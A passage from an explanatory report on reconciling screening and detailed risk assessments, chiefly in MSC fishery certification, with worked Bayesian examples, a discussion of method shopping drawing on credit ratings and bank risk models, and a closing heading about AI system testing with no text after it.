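Disagreement is more worrying when a screen clears a species that an analysis then flags. Agencies rarely discover such cases in a tiered assessment, because they seldom analyse species that the screen has cleared. The analysis may have raised a false alarm, or the screen may have relied on a false assumption, such as a species range taken from an outdated map. If the map is outdated, the assessor should recheck every other species that the screen cleared using it.

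### Combining the two results

Bayes' rule shows how likely danger is after each combination of results. In the last section's example, 10% of cases are dangerous, the screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and the analysis has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If assessors apply both methods to 1,000 cases, and the methods make their errors independently, the results are:

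| Screen | Analysis | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 76 | 36 | 68% |
| Flagged | Cleared | 19 | 324 | 5.5% |
| Cleared | Flagged | 4 | 54 | 6.9% |
| Cleared | Cleared | 1 | 486 | 0.2% |

An assessor with only one case can get the same figures from odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs in dangerous cases divided by how often it occurs in safe ones:

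Flagged, then cleared: 1/9 × (0.95 ÷ 0.40) × (0.20 ÷ 0.90) = 0.059, a chance of 5.5%

Cleared, then flagged: 1/9 × (0.05 ÷ 0.60) × (0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 0.074, a chance of 6.9%

Whichever way the two methods disagree, the chance that the species is dangerous ends up nearly the same, and below the 10% that the assessor started with. If the screen flags a species and the analysis then clears it, the chance falls from 21% to 5.5%. If the screen clears a species and the analysis then flags it, the chance rises from 0.9% to 6.9%. In this second case 54 of the 58 species are safe, so an assessor who immediately blamed the screen would usually be wrong.

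The table also shows that a tiered assessment makes most of its mistakes in the detailed analysis. The screen wrongly clears five dangerous cases, and the analysis then wrongly clears 19 of those that the screen had caught. An agency that worries only about its screen would overlook most of the dangerous cases that get through.

The 6.9% is much less reliable than the 5.5% because it depends more heavily on the screen's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 75% instead of 95%, the chance of danger after "flagged, then cleared" would fall only from 5.5% to 4.4%, while the chance after "cleared, then flagged" would rise from 6.9% to 27%. An assessor shouldn't rely on the screen's published sensitivity to interpret this second kind of disagreement, because the disagreement itself calls that figure into question.

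Counting the cases that the screen clears but the analysis flags also does little to distinguish a good screen from a poor one. The analysis would flag about 11% of cleared cases if the screen's sensitivity were 95%, and about 13% if it were 75%. An agency would have to study the flagged cases further to find out how many were really in danger.

### When both methods make the same mistakes

The calculation multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the methods' errors are independent. The analysis must be no more likely to miss a dangerous case when the screen has missed it, and no more likely to flag a safe case when the screen has flagged it. Methods that share a map, a catch record or an expert will often break these conditions.

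The next table shows how much the overlap between the two methods' errors matters. Each method's overall sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, and only the overlap changes.

| Overlap between errors | Both flag | Flagged, then cleared | Cleared, then flagged | Both clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 68% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| The analysis misses every dangerous case that the screen misses | 69% | 4.4% | 0% | 1.0% |
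| The analysis raises false alarms only where the screen does | 46% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.2% |

The last two rows are extremes, and real methods will fall between them. Still, the chance of danger after "cleared, then flagged" can range from 0% to 100%, depending on a fact that assessors almost never know. In the middle row, a species that both methods clear has a 1.0% chance of being in danger, slightly more than the 0.9% after the screen alone. The second clearance adds no reassurance, even though the file would show two favourable results.

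Under MSC's rules, PSA can share an input with the consequence analysis, which assesses how fishing has already changed a target stock. Some small fish near the bottom of the food chain gather in dense schools, which makes them easy to catch even when fishing covers little of their range. MSC therefore tells certifiers to give important fish of this kind the worst PSA mark for overlap, unless the consequence score is 80 or more. For the invented fish of the earlier sections, raising that mark from 1 to 3 would lower the converted PSA score from 84 to 65 under the standard formula. Because a poor consequence score can lead to a poor PSA score, a certifier who treated the two as independent warnings would be counting the same evidence twice.

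### What to check first

Before combining two results, the assessor should check that they measure the same thing. A stock can be badly depleted but recovering, or still large but shrinking fast. If one method measures the size of the stock and the other the death rate from fishing, they may disagree even though both are right.

The two methods may also cover different amounts of fishing. If two fleets each fish 20% of a stock's range without overlapping, PSA scores overlap as 2 for either fleet alone and 3 for both together. MSC has certifiers count only the fishery under assessment when they use PSA for endangered and protected animals. Five fleets could therefore each get a low-risk score for overlap with the same turtles while their combined catch drives the population down. A detailed analysis of the turtles would include all five fleets.

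Timing can also make the two methods disagree. MSC gives the example of a fish that lives between the surface and 100 metres, and fishing gear that reaches down only 10 metres. The fish's chance of meeting the gear is low, but it becomes high if the fish gathers near the surface at night and the boats fish at night. A screen based on the full depth range and an analysis based on night-time catches would disagree for that reason alone.

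Next, the assessor should list which inputs were defaults. A high PSA score may mean only that nobody has measured something, or that stakeholders disagreed, because MSC requires the more precautionary score when they can't reach a consensus. A detailed analysis has defaults too, as in the example where the assumed share of the stock remaining determined whether the analysis found overfishing.

Measured inputs can also mislead. PSA treats birds with high adult survival as slow to recover, because long-lived birds usually breed slowly. The Balearic shearwater, a seabird that often dies in fishing gear, has a published survival rate of 0.809 a year. This is just below the 0.81 cut-off for the safest score, so deaths from fishing would make the bird look more resilient to fishing. MSC tells certifiers to instead use the closely related Manx shearwater's rate of 0.93, which gives a score of 2.

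The last check is to find the input that causes the gap by changing one at a time until the results agree. When the age and size at which the invented fish matured were unknown, PSA put it at high risk, with a V of 3.37. SAFE put it just within its limit, using a formula that needed neither fact. If one of the two missing marks is really 1 and the other is no higher than 2, V falls to 3.13 or less and the fish is at medium risk. The SAFE result depends on the share of fish that the net holds, as the earlier check showed. Measuring that share and the fish's age and size at maturity could settle the matter, and both would cost far less than a full stock assessment.

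### Choosing a rule

If the two methods still disagree after these checks, the assessor needs a rule for deciding. The table compares three simple rules, using the 1,000 cases above and assuming independent errors. A miss costs 1,000, as in the last section. The totals leave out the cost of the two methods, which is the same under every rule.

| Take precautions if | Dangerous cases missed | Safe cases affected | Total cost if a false alarm costs 50 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 500 |
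|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis flags the case | 20 | 90 | 24,500 | 65,000 |
| Either method flags it | 1 | 414 | 21,700 | 208,000 |
| Both methods flag it | 24 | 36 | 25,800 | 42,000 |

Trusting the detailed analysis does not have the lowest cost in either column. With these figures, it is the best of the three rules only if the cost of a false alarm is between about 59 and 74. Outside that range, the screen's result should still count, because the analysis is not accurate enough to override it. If the analysis had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, trusting it would be best for any false-alarm cost from about 14 to 176. The rule therefore suits a well-studied stock but fails when the analysis consists largely of borrowed defaults, which is common for the species that people screen.

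Taking the more cautious result works well when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It fails when false alarms do serious harm, and they become more common as assessors add methods, because each method is another chance to flag a safe case. It also gives opponents of a fishery a reason to ask for more tests, much as a rule that accepted any clearance would give supporters a reason to ask for them.

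Averaging the two results has no good justification when the methods measure different things. Scores of 60 and 100 have the same average as two scores of 80, so the average hides the warning in the first pair. Averaging probabilities also loses evidence when independent methods agree. In the example, a flag from the screen alone means a 21% chance of danger, and a flag from the analysis alone means 47%. The average is 34%, but the true chance when both flag a case is 68%. Averaging makes more sense when two methods estimate the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel out, as with the combined forecasts described earlier.

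Investigating the disagreement is often the best response, if the result could change the decision and the work costs less than the loss it might prevent. This fails when nobody can get the data in time. For example, finding out how fast a deep-sea shark breeds could take many years, and boats may keep fishing while scientists look. An agency that investigates should therefore decide what protection applies in the meantime and what it will do if it has no answer by a set date.

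### How MSC combines two scores

MSC's rule for target stocks mixes these approaches. It is a rare example of a written rule for combining conflicting results. However, it does not settle disagreements between a screen and a detailed analysis, because PSA and the consequence analysis are both screening methods for fisheries with limited data.

For the consequence analysis, the certifier picks the feature of the stock that people have affected most: its size, its range, its capacity to reproduce, or its mix of ages, sizes and sexes. If any change is too small to tell apart from natural variation, the score is 100. A change that may be detectable but has minimal effect on the population scores 80. The score is 60 if the stock is fished as hard as it can bear, but without lasting harm to its ability to replace itself, and anything worse fails. If trend data are limited, MSC has certifiers enter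 60, and if there are none, it does not allow them to assess the fishery against the standard.

The certifier then averages this with the converted PSA score, except that one low score can fail the fishery or keep its score below 80.

| Consequence score | PSA score | Midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 92 | 92, passes outright |
| 100 | 70 | 85 | Just under 80, passes with conditions |
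| 60 | 90 | 75 | 75, passes with conditions |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60, passes with conditions |
| 100 | 58 | 79 | Fails |

In all five rows, the lower score alone determines whether the fishery fails, passes with conditions or passes outright. Averaging changes only the number within that category, so MSC has in effect chosen the more cautious result. The last two rows show the main drawback of this choice: a stock with no sign of harm fails because its PSA score is two points short, while a stock that barely meets the pass mark on both methods passes. Because PSA distinguishes poorly between stocks in the middle of its range, a two-point shortfall is very weak evidence that the first stock is in more danger.

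There is still a good argument for letting PSA overrule a healthy trend, because PSA assesses the harm fishing could do, while the consequence analysis covers only its effects so far. If boats have only recently begun to catch a slow-breeding fish, the population may show no change for years, and PSA could be the only warning. A stock that boats have fished steadily for 50 years without harm would get the same combination of scores. A certifier who knows how long the fishery has existed can tell these cases apart, but MSC's combining rule treats them identically.

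A conditional pass also requires the fishery to address the doubt about its stock. It has to propose a plan that can raise the score to 80, and certifiers may rerun PSA with the planned changes to see whether it would. A fishery can't change how fast its fish breed, so the plan has to reduce how many the boats catch or kill, or supply missing facts that had received a default mark. According to MSC, certifiers can use the RBF again at the next full assessment only if the score has reached 80 by then.

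### Ten points or all the evidence

MSC allows a 10-point adjustment because certifiers often know things that neither screening method takes into account. To avoid counting a fact twice, certifiers must use information that the attribute scores did not already cover. They could lower the score if so few breeding animals remain that any deaths from fishing might harm the population, or if the fishing is unusually intense. They could raise it if good data from the fishery show that the boats almost never encounter the species.

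The 10-point limit makes results more predictable, but it does not depend on how strong the evidence is. A species that scores 45 can rise only to 55 and still fails, even if observers on every trip have recorded no catches, while one that scores 51 can pass on much weaker evidence. Under Bayes' rule, stronger evidence changes the estimate more. If a flagged case has a 21% chance of danger, evidence twice as likely to appear in a safe case as in a dangerous one lowers that chance to about 12%, and evidence ten times as likely lowers it to about 3%.

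The limit also doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Two certifiers who start from 70 could end up at 60 and 80, so one would impose conditions and the other would pass the fishery without any. If they start from 65, one could fail a fishery that the other passes.

The October 2026 proposal would replace this limit with a requirement to weigh all reliable evidence. If the RBF result were the only evidence, it would remain the basis for the score. MSC says the change should make scoring more transparent and remove unnecessary obstacles for fisheries that are working to meet their conditions. The announced change does not cover target stocks, so it does not affect the rule for combining PSA with the consequence analysis.

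This would fix the problem of the species that scores 45. Certifiers would have to consider strong evidence and could give it as much weight as it warrants, in either direction. However, they would lose the only fixed limit on their discretion, and the proposal as announced has no rule for how much weight a given piece of evidence should get. One certifier might treat three years without a recorded catch as decisive, while another might discount it because observers were aboard for only a few trips.

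MSC would also check the evidence behind a score using its Evidence Requirements Framework, but it is loosening that framework at the same time. MSC says the framework's requirements had in practice become a pass-or-fail test for many fisheries and had kept out well-managed ones, especially those that catch fish by hand or with pole and line. In the 2025 draft, the framework helps certifiers consider and document their evidence but no longer prescribes how they score. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they leave much more to the certifier's judgement, both on whether evidence is good enough and on how far it should move the score.

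The new approach is probably better for cases with strong outside evidence, and worse for the many cases where the evidence is thin and certifiers could reasonably disagree. MSC could keep most of the benefit by asking certifiers to record the RBF score before looking at other evidence, then state how much they adjusted it for each further piece of evidence and why. Reviewers could then see whether different certifiers gave the same kind of evidence similar weight.

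MSC also has time to measure the problem before the rules take effect, which it expects in early 2028. It plans pilot tests in which assessors apply the proposals to real fisheries as a desk exercise, and it lists consistent application among the things its testing should confirm. The most informative test would give several teams the same file to score independently, then compare their scores under the old and new rules. If teams using the new rule often reached different verdicts on the same fishery, MSC would need to give firmer guidance on weighing evidence or replace the old limit with a wider one.

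## What happens when assessors can pick the method that scores better?

Certifiers who weigh the same evidence differently will be too generous with some fisheries and too strict with others, and over many assessments these errors partly cancel out. The errors stop cancelling out if someone can see or guess what two methods would give and uses the more favourable result. This practice, called method shopping, makes scores too high on average even when both methods are unbiased and everyone applies them honestly.

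### How much the choice adds

Suppose two methods estimate the same true score, and their results, X and Y, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. Neither method runs high or low on average. The higher result is the midpoint of the two plus half the gap between them:

higher result = (X + Y) ÷ 2 + |X − Y| ÷ 2

The midpoint equals the true score on average, so all of the bias comes from the gap. If the errors are independent, X − Y has a standard deviation of σ√2. The average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so:

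bias = ½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π, or about 0.56σ

If σ is 8 points, choosing the higher result adds 4.5 points on average. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the gap between the two results is usually smaller and the bias falls to σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

A few points can change the result when a fishery scores near the pass mark. Suppose a fishery has a true score of 75 and needs 80 to pass outright. If σ is 8, one method passes it 27% of the time. Two independent methods both score it below 80 54% of the time (0.734 × 0.734), so an assessor who can pick the higher score passes it 46% of the time.

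| Correlation between the errors | Average bias of the higher score | Chance that a fishery with a true score of 75 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 points | 46% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | 40% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 points | 35% |
| 1 (the methods always agree) | none | 27% |

With three independent methods to choose from, the chance rises to 60%, and with five it is 79%.

Picking the method that scores better also favours inaccurate methods. If one method has a σ of 8 and the other a σ of 2, the accurate one passes this fishery less than 1% of the time, so almost every pass comes from the inaccurate one. An adviser who learned from experience which method gets clients a pass would recommend the inaccurate one.

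Taking the better result helps sound fisheries too. A fishery with a true score of 85 passes 73% of the time with one method and 93% of the time when assessors take the better of two results. A regulator who cared mostly about avoiding false alarms could openly adopt this rule, which is the same as taking precautions only when both methods flag a case. The last section compared that rule with others.

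The harm comes from hiding the less favourable result. In the last section's example of 1,000 cases, the detailed analysis cleared 830, of which 20 were dangerous. Someone who knows only that the analysis cleared a case would put the chance of danger at 2.4%. If the screen had flagged the case first and nobody reported the flag, the actual chance is 5.5%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described a more general form of this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, because the winner is often an option whose estimate was too high. This happens even if nobody has an interest in the result. If a seafood buyer scores ten equally good fisheries, each with an error of 8 points, the top score will be about 12 points too high on average.

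### Shopping for credit ratings

A company that sells bonds usually pays the agencies that rate them, and it can shop for ratings if it can consult several agencies and publish only the best result. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this with honest agencies and investors who do not allow for the ratings they never see. In the model, ratings of simple assets stay accurate because the agencies mostly agree, so choosing the best rating makes little difference. Ratings of complex assets become inflated because the agencies disagree. This fits the formula above, in which the bias is proportional to σ.

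Later tests gave mixed support for the idea of ratings shopping. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that securities built from pools of loans were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 if only one agency had rated them. Shopping would produce this pattern, since a lone rating may be the most favorable of several opinions.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the opposite pattern for one type of security. Among the slices with the top rating, those rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone can't easily explain this. They attribute it to an agency loosening its ratings when its competitor had more lenient assumptions. Both tests are indirect, because ratings that issuers turn down usually leave no public record.

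If issuers hide bad ratings, a regulator can make them publish every rating. That would not help if agencies compete for business by becoming more lenient, because all the published ratings would be too high.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking provides better evidence because researchers can compare a bank's estimate of risk with what happened to the loan. Regulators require banks to hold capital (money from their owners that can absorb losses), and banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

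Before 2007, bank capital rules sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a flat charge. The Basel II reform then let banks choose between a similar standard approach and their own risk models, which supervisors had to approve. Under the models, a loan to a safer borrower needs less capital. The reform therefore let the banks being assessed replace a crude score with their own detailed analysis.

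Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany using records of individual loans up to 2012. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its models and others in portfolios still awaiting approval. The researchers could therefore compare two banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. Both banks estimated the probability that the firm would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate determined how much capital its loan needed.

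When a bank's estimate affected its required capital, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, this cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap, because the banks were estimating the same thing about the same firm.

The estimates were also too low compared with actual defaults. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the models by €34.7 billion, or 76%. In the same banks, estimates for loans still awaiting approval to use the models did not have this downward bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported.

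Underestimation was greatest where banks gained most from it. It was worse at banks that were short of capital and at those whose business was mostly lending. It was also worse for firms with low default probabilities, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital, and under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

When an existing loan moved from the standard approach to a model, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so bankers do not seem to have gone back and lowered their existing estimates. The underestimation was worst in loans that banks made after the reform. In 2010, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes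 less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value.

This is only partly a case of method shopping, because a bank that adopted the models eventually had to use them for all its loan portfolios. It couldn't keep the standard approach wherever that gave a lower charge. Banks had most of their freedom in how they designed the models. Many had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor could hardly check every choice. A rule that fixes which method applies would not have prevented this.

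The models may still have done some good, because banks that used them increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. Behn and colleagues do not weigh the benefits of this lending against the extra risk. But only the largest banks could afford the models, so the lower charges went to the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

### Penalties and floors

One way to discourage low estimates is to penalise a bank when its losses exceed its prediction. Suppose a bank saves 10 by understating its risk and has a 30% chance of getting caught. A penalty of 20 costs it 6 on average, so understating the risk still pays. The penalty would have to be more than 33 to deter the bank, unless it is especially risk-averse.

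Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, argues that the penalties for banks whose models understate trading losses are too weak. These banks must hold up to a third more capital and may have to revise the model. In data on 17 banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2019, banks that had understated their risk more often were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. After a 2013 US reform meant to capture trading risk better, American banks reported 35% less risk and understated it 50% more.

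The sample is small and relies largely on the banks' own reports. Still, it shows how hard it is to make penalties work, even where a regulator can count each year how often losses exceeded the forecast. A fisheries regulator would usually have to wait much longer to learn that a score was wrong, and by then the boats may have new owners.

Regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from using its own models. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on an output floor of 72.5%. A bank calculates the total risk of all its assets with both its models and the standard formulas, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard figure.

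If the standard formulas require €10 billion of capital and the models require €5 billion, the bank must hold €7.25 billion. If the models require €9 billion, it must hold €9 billion.

Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. Under EU law, the floor started at 50% in 2025 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. Canada's regulator paused its planned increases in 2025, when its floor was 67.5%.

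The main objection is that the floor makes capital less sensitive to risk. If accurate models calculate a requirement of €5 billion for one bank and €7 billion for another, both must still hold €7.25 billion. The first bank could also replace safe loans with riskier ones in the same standard category without holding more capital, until its modelled requirement reached €7.25 billion. The floor brings back some of the distortion that the models were meant to remove.

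The floor also leaves a lot of room for models that understate risk. The same-firm comparison in Germany found that capital was 12.5% to 17.5% too low. If an unbiased model would have given the same capital requirement as the standard formula, an understatement of that size would fit within the 27.5% discount that the floor allows. The floor is therefore useful mainly against extreme results. Its advantage is that a regulator can enforce it without understanding the model.

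### How MSC limits the choice

In MSC certification, an independent certifier chooses the method, but works under contract to the fishery. Certifiers could pass many more fisheries by using whichever method scored better, the RBF or the default assessment, so MSC restricts the choice. The details below are from MSC's 2023 rules, which it has since amended and is now revising again.

MSC starts with trigger rules, which depend on what data exist.

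| What the certifier is scoring | When the certifier uses the RBF |
|---|---|
| Target stocks and most other caught species | No reference points for the stock's status are available |
| Endangered and protected species | The population's status is unknown relative to a set conservation goal, or no independent source has measured the fishery's direct impact on it |
| Habitats | Quantitative data are missing on the habitats themselves or on the gear's effect on them |
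| Ecosystems | No quantitative data are available on the fishery's impact |

Certifiers are not allowed to work out their own reference points to decide which method applies. Otherwise, a certifier could create a convenient reference point and move a data-poor stock into the default assessment.

For target stocks, the certifier also can't switch to the RBF on the grounds that the stock assessment is uncertain if some form of indicators and reference points exists. Every stock assessment is uncertain, so without this MSC rule a fishery with a bad result could always find a reason to dismiss that result.

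Under this rule, a certifier has to use the default assessment even when the stock assessment consists largely of borrowed assumptions. MSC has accepted some bad assessments to remove an excuse anyone could use to avoid the default. That seems reasonable, provided the certifier can still mark the fishery down for poor information.

Certifiers also cannot change methods after the visit to the fishery. If they learn during the visit that the data are better than expected, they can drop the RBF and use the default assessment, but if they find that more species or habitats need the RBF, they must announce this and make another visit.

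The deadline for choosing a method comes rather late. MSC tells certifiers to gather the facts for a PSA before the visit, and anyone who has them can work out the score in a few minutes, so a certifier could know roughly what the RBF would give before having to choose. Setting the deadline before the certifier collects the attributes would remove this opportunity, although many of them are in public databases anyway.

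Certifiers must also publish a form that explains why they plan to use the RBF, and allow at least 30 days for comments. They must record why they accepted or rejected each comment, then reconsider the decision. A conservation group that knows of a stock assessment can point it out before scoring begins. This works only if such groups have time to read the notices, and a small fishery far from any university may attract no comments.

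Someone could also pick an old result because it scores better. MSC accepts a result only if the certifier applied the method within a year of publishing the first draft report, and if no major update has since replaced that version of the rules.

Finally, MSC caps some scores. A certifier who uses PSA only on the main species in the catch, or who scores species in groups, can give that indicator no more than 80. The caps reduce the gain from a quicker assessment, but 80 is still an outright pass.

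### Does precaution push fisheries towards the default assessment?

MSC also relies on incentives, since the precaution in the RBF gives fisheries a reason to use the conventional process when they have data.

The incentive works for a healthy stock, but may fail for a depleted one. PSA does not measure the current state of the stock, so precaution can't be relied on to push its score below what a full assessment would give. Here are two invented fisheries whose stocks breed equally fast and face the same gear:

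| Stock | Default score | RBF score | Result if the fishery could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90 | 70 | 90, passes outright |
| Depleted | 50 (fails) | 70 | 70, passes with conditions |

The healthy fishery would choose the default assessment and the depleted one would choose the RBF, so precaution deters only the fishery that is not a concern. The consequence analysis might detect the depleted stock if trend data show a decline, but a stock that collapsed before the records began could look stable. In practice, the trigger rule should stop the depleted fishery from using the RBF, because a default score of 50 requires reference points, so the incentive adds little.

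The trigger rule does not help if nobody has produced reference points. Suppose a fishery's managers think their stock has a 40% chance of being healthy and a 60% chance of being depleted, with the scores above. If they pay for a stock assessment, they have a 40% chance of a pass. If they don't, they get a conditional pass under the RBF. The precautionary default gives managers a reason to research missing facts such as age at maturity, but not to find out how many fish are left.

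MSC's reassessment rule limits this problem because a certifier can use the RBF again only if the score has reached 80. A fishery in this position would eventually have to improve its score or undergo the default assessment.

Using the RBF for a target stock also changes how certifiers score other indicators. MSC has them skip the indicator on rebuilding, because the RBF cannot show whether the stock is depleted. They automatically give a score of 80 to the indicator on the quality of the stock assessment. They also use a different version of the indicator on monitoring, because a fishery with limited data could not be expected to meet the usual one. Each change has a sensible reason, but together they could make the RBF more attractive.

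The effect depends on how MSC averages scores. Seafood Watch (2013), a programme that rates seafood for consumers, described an earlier version of the standard. In that version, stock status and management each counted for half of the target stock's score, which had to be at least 80. The table applies that weighting to an invented fishery with no rebuilding score.

| | Default assessment | RBF, same stock status score | RBF, stock status score 5 points lower |
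|---|---|---|---|
| Stock status | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Harvest strategy | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harvest control rules | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Monitoring | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Quality of the stock assessment | 60 | 80 (automatic) | 80 (automatic) |
| Combined score | 77.5, fails | 80, passes | 77.5, fails |

The automatic 80 adds 20 points on one indicator, enough here to turn a fail into a pass. But a five-point drop in the stock status score cancels that out, so a fishery gains nothing overall if the RBF usually scores stock status more than five points lower. If the fishery would have scored 100 for its stock assessment, the automatic 80 would lower its score. MSC could find out how often the RBF gives the higher overall score by scoring a sample of well-studied fisheries both ways.

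Seafood Watch noticed that the RBF somewhat relaxed the information requirements for non-target species, but concluded that this did not justify scoring fisheries that used it for those species differently. However, it accepted MSC certification as a sign that seafood was at least a "Good Alternative", the middle of its three ratings, only when the fishery had enough data on the target stock for the standard method. It did not assess fisheries that used the RBF for target stocks. A buyer can make the same distinction if the certificate shows which method the certifier used.

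### The trigger rules proposed in October 2026

Under the proposals, certifiers would use the RBF only when the available information is too limited to determine the fishery's direct effects. MSC would define how much information is enough and how good it must be. The test would apply to all non-target species, including endangered ones, and would replace the conservation goal in the current rule. MSC would also make clear that certifiers can use the RBF for any target species, including krill and small fish near the bottom of the food chain.

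MSC's stated reason is consistency, since a clearer threshold based on information should lead different assessors to the same method. Other changes would make the methods more alike. For non-target species and habitats, certifiers would judge all the information behind an RBF score by the default information requirements and the Evidence Requirements Framework. Under the 2023 rules, neither applies to a species scored with the RBF. Certifiers would have less to gain from choosing the RBF if the evidence had to meet the same test under either method.

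Whether the new trigger is harder to manipulate depends on the definition of "sufficient". The current trigger is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether reference points exist. The proposed one is more relevant, but two assessors could honestly disagree about whether five years of partial observer records are sufficient. A numerical minimum, such as a set share of fishing trips with an observer on board, would keep most of the advantages of both.

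MSC would also replace the separate RBF notice with information in the main assessment announcement, including important data gaps and, where appropriate, draft RBF scores. People could comment without attending the site visit. Publishing draft scores early would show the fishery its likely RBF result while it could still argue about whether the RBF applies. Everyone else would see the draft scores too, so they could easily spot a later switch to the default assessment.

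There is official evidence that assessors have applied MSC's rules inconsistently. In its terms of reference for the revisions, MSC (2025) says it opened the review early because the standard had significant unintended consequences and because there were "widespread and irreconcilable inconsistencies" in how people interpret or apply its standards or policies. The review covers the RBF's trigger rules, among many other things.

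Two certifiers can read an unclear rule differently without caring about the result, so inconsistency is not evidence of shopping, and MSC does not accuse anyone of choosing methods to get a pass. To look for shopping, a researcher could take fisheries for which the trigger rule was unclear, score them both ways, and pick out those that pass under only one method. If certifiers ignored the result, they should have used the passing method about as often as a neutral panel would have. The published forms that justify each use of the RBF would be a good place to start.

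### When a change of method is justified

Assessors often have good reasons to change methods. A new survey may provide reference points that a stock lacked, or a biologist may point out that a method does not suit the species. A screening method can also be the right choice from the start. MSC gives the example of an octopus fishery in Asturias, Spain, where certifiers used the RBF to assess the state of the stock.

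A useful test is whether the assessor would have made the same change if the results had been reversed. A change made because the map of the species' range is out of date passes this test, since the map is wrong whichever result it supports. A change made because the screen seems too strict for the fishery passes only if the assessor can point to a fact about the fishery that the screen leaves out.

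Switching methods for good reasons can still bias results if assessors look for those reasons selectively. Suppose a close check would find a real flaw in 30% of assessments, and the assessor then starts again with a different method. The fishery with a true score of 75 passes 27% of the time on the first attempt. If the assessor checks only failed assessments, 30% of them get a second attempt, and 27% of those succeed. The fishery's overall chance of passing rises to 32%, even though every change had a valid reason. If the assessor checks passes and fails equally closely, the chance stays at 27%.

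The order of the steps can help show which kind of change has taken place. A tiered assessment routinely replaces a high-risk score with the result of a detailed analysis. This is not shopping, because the rule for doing so was set beforehand and both results stay on the record. It would become shopping if the agency ordered a third method whenever the analysis confirmed the risk, and stopped as soon as a method cleared the species.

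### Comparing the remedies

The next table compares the results of different rules for two fisheries, using the same two independent methods with an error of 8 points. Ideally, the first fishery would never pass outright and the second always would.

| Rule | True score of 75 passes | True score of 85 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Use one method, chosen beforehand | 27% | 73% |
| Use the better result | 46% | 93% |
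| Use the worse result | 7% | 54% |
| Average the two results | 19% | 81% |
| Use the better result, but raise the pass mark to 83.5 | 27% | 82% |

Choosing the method in advance removes the bias and takes almost no extra work, but it discards the second method's information. In this example, averaging is better for both fisheries, although this depends on the two methods measuring the same thing about equally well. Choosing in advance is most useful when nobody can afford two assessments, as is usual when data are scarce. The rule has to be specific enough that the fishery can't dispute it afterwards, and the choice has to be made before anyone can work out the scores.

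Reporting every result lets readers weigh the results themselves. It is the best remedy when the assessor has already applied both methods, and it makes a justified change of method easy to defend. But it is hard to enforce, because an assessor can do a rough PSA and never mention it. Registering an assessment before the work begins makes a missing result easier to notice, but can't reveal a calculation done in private.

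Correcting for selection also works in theory. Raising the pass mark by 3.5 points returns the first fishery's chance of passing to 27% while still helping the second. But the right correction depends on how many methods the assessor tried, how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap. Regulators rarely know any of these, and an assessor who hides the second result will avoid the correction.

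Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which is to combine each estimate with what is already known about similar options. Suppose that true scores for a certain type of fishery average 70, with a standard deviation of 6. If a method with an error of 8 points gives one of them 82, the best estimate of its true score is:

70 + (82 − 70) × 6² ÷ (6² + 8²) = 74.3

If the 82 was the higher of two independent results and nobody reported the other, the best estimate falls only a little further, to 73.4. Most of the correction is for the method's inaccuracy, and less than a point is for picking the higher score. A regulator who stopped assessors from picking the higher score would therefore still have to be wary of high scores from an unreliable method. Applying the correction to a real fishery would be controversial, since it would mark down an excellent fishery because similar ones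 are mediocre.

An independent choice of method is one made by someone who does not benefit from the result. For example, MSC could have a separate panel decide which method applies before the fishery hires a certifier. A panel would handle unclear cases better than a fixed rule, but it may have its own preferences. If it expected blame for every collapsed stock, it might choose the stricter method each time. The people who supply the inputs also have to be independent. German supervisors approved every bank model before its use, but the estimates still came out too low because the banks had built the models and knew far more about the loans than the supervisors did.

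For a fishery with limited data, the most practical combination is a fixed trigger rule, a panel for unclear cases, and publication of any other result the assessor has calculated. MSC already has much of this. The cheapest improvement would be to settle on the method before the certifier gathers the PSA attributes, reconsider it only if there is new evidence about the data, and publish both scores if the method changes. MSC could also pay a second team to apply the unused method to a random sample of fisheries each year. This would show whether certifiers tend to use the more favourable method, and would add to the few existing comparisons of screening scores with fuller assessments.

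## Can quick tests stand in for a detailed risk analysis of an AI system?

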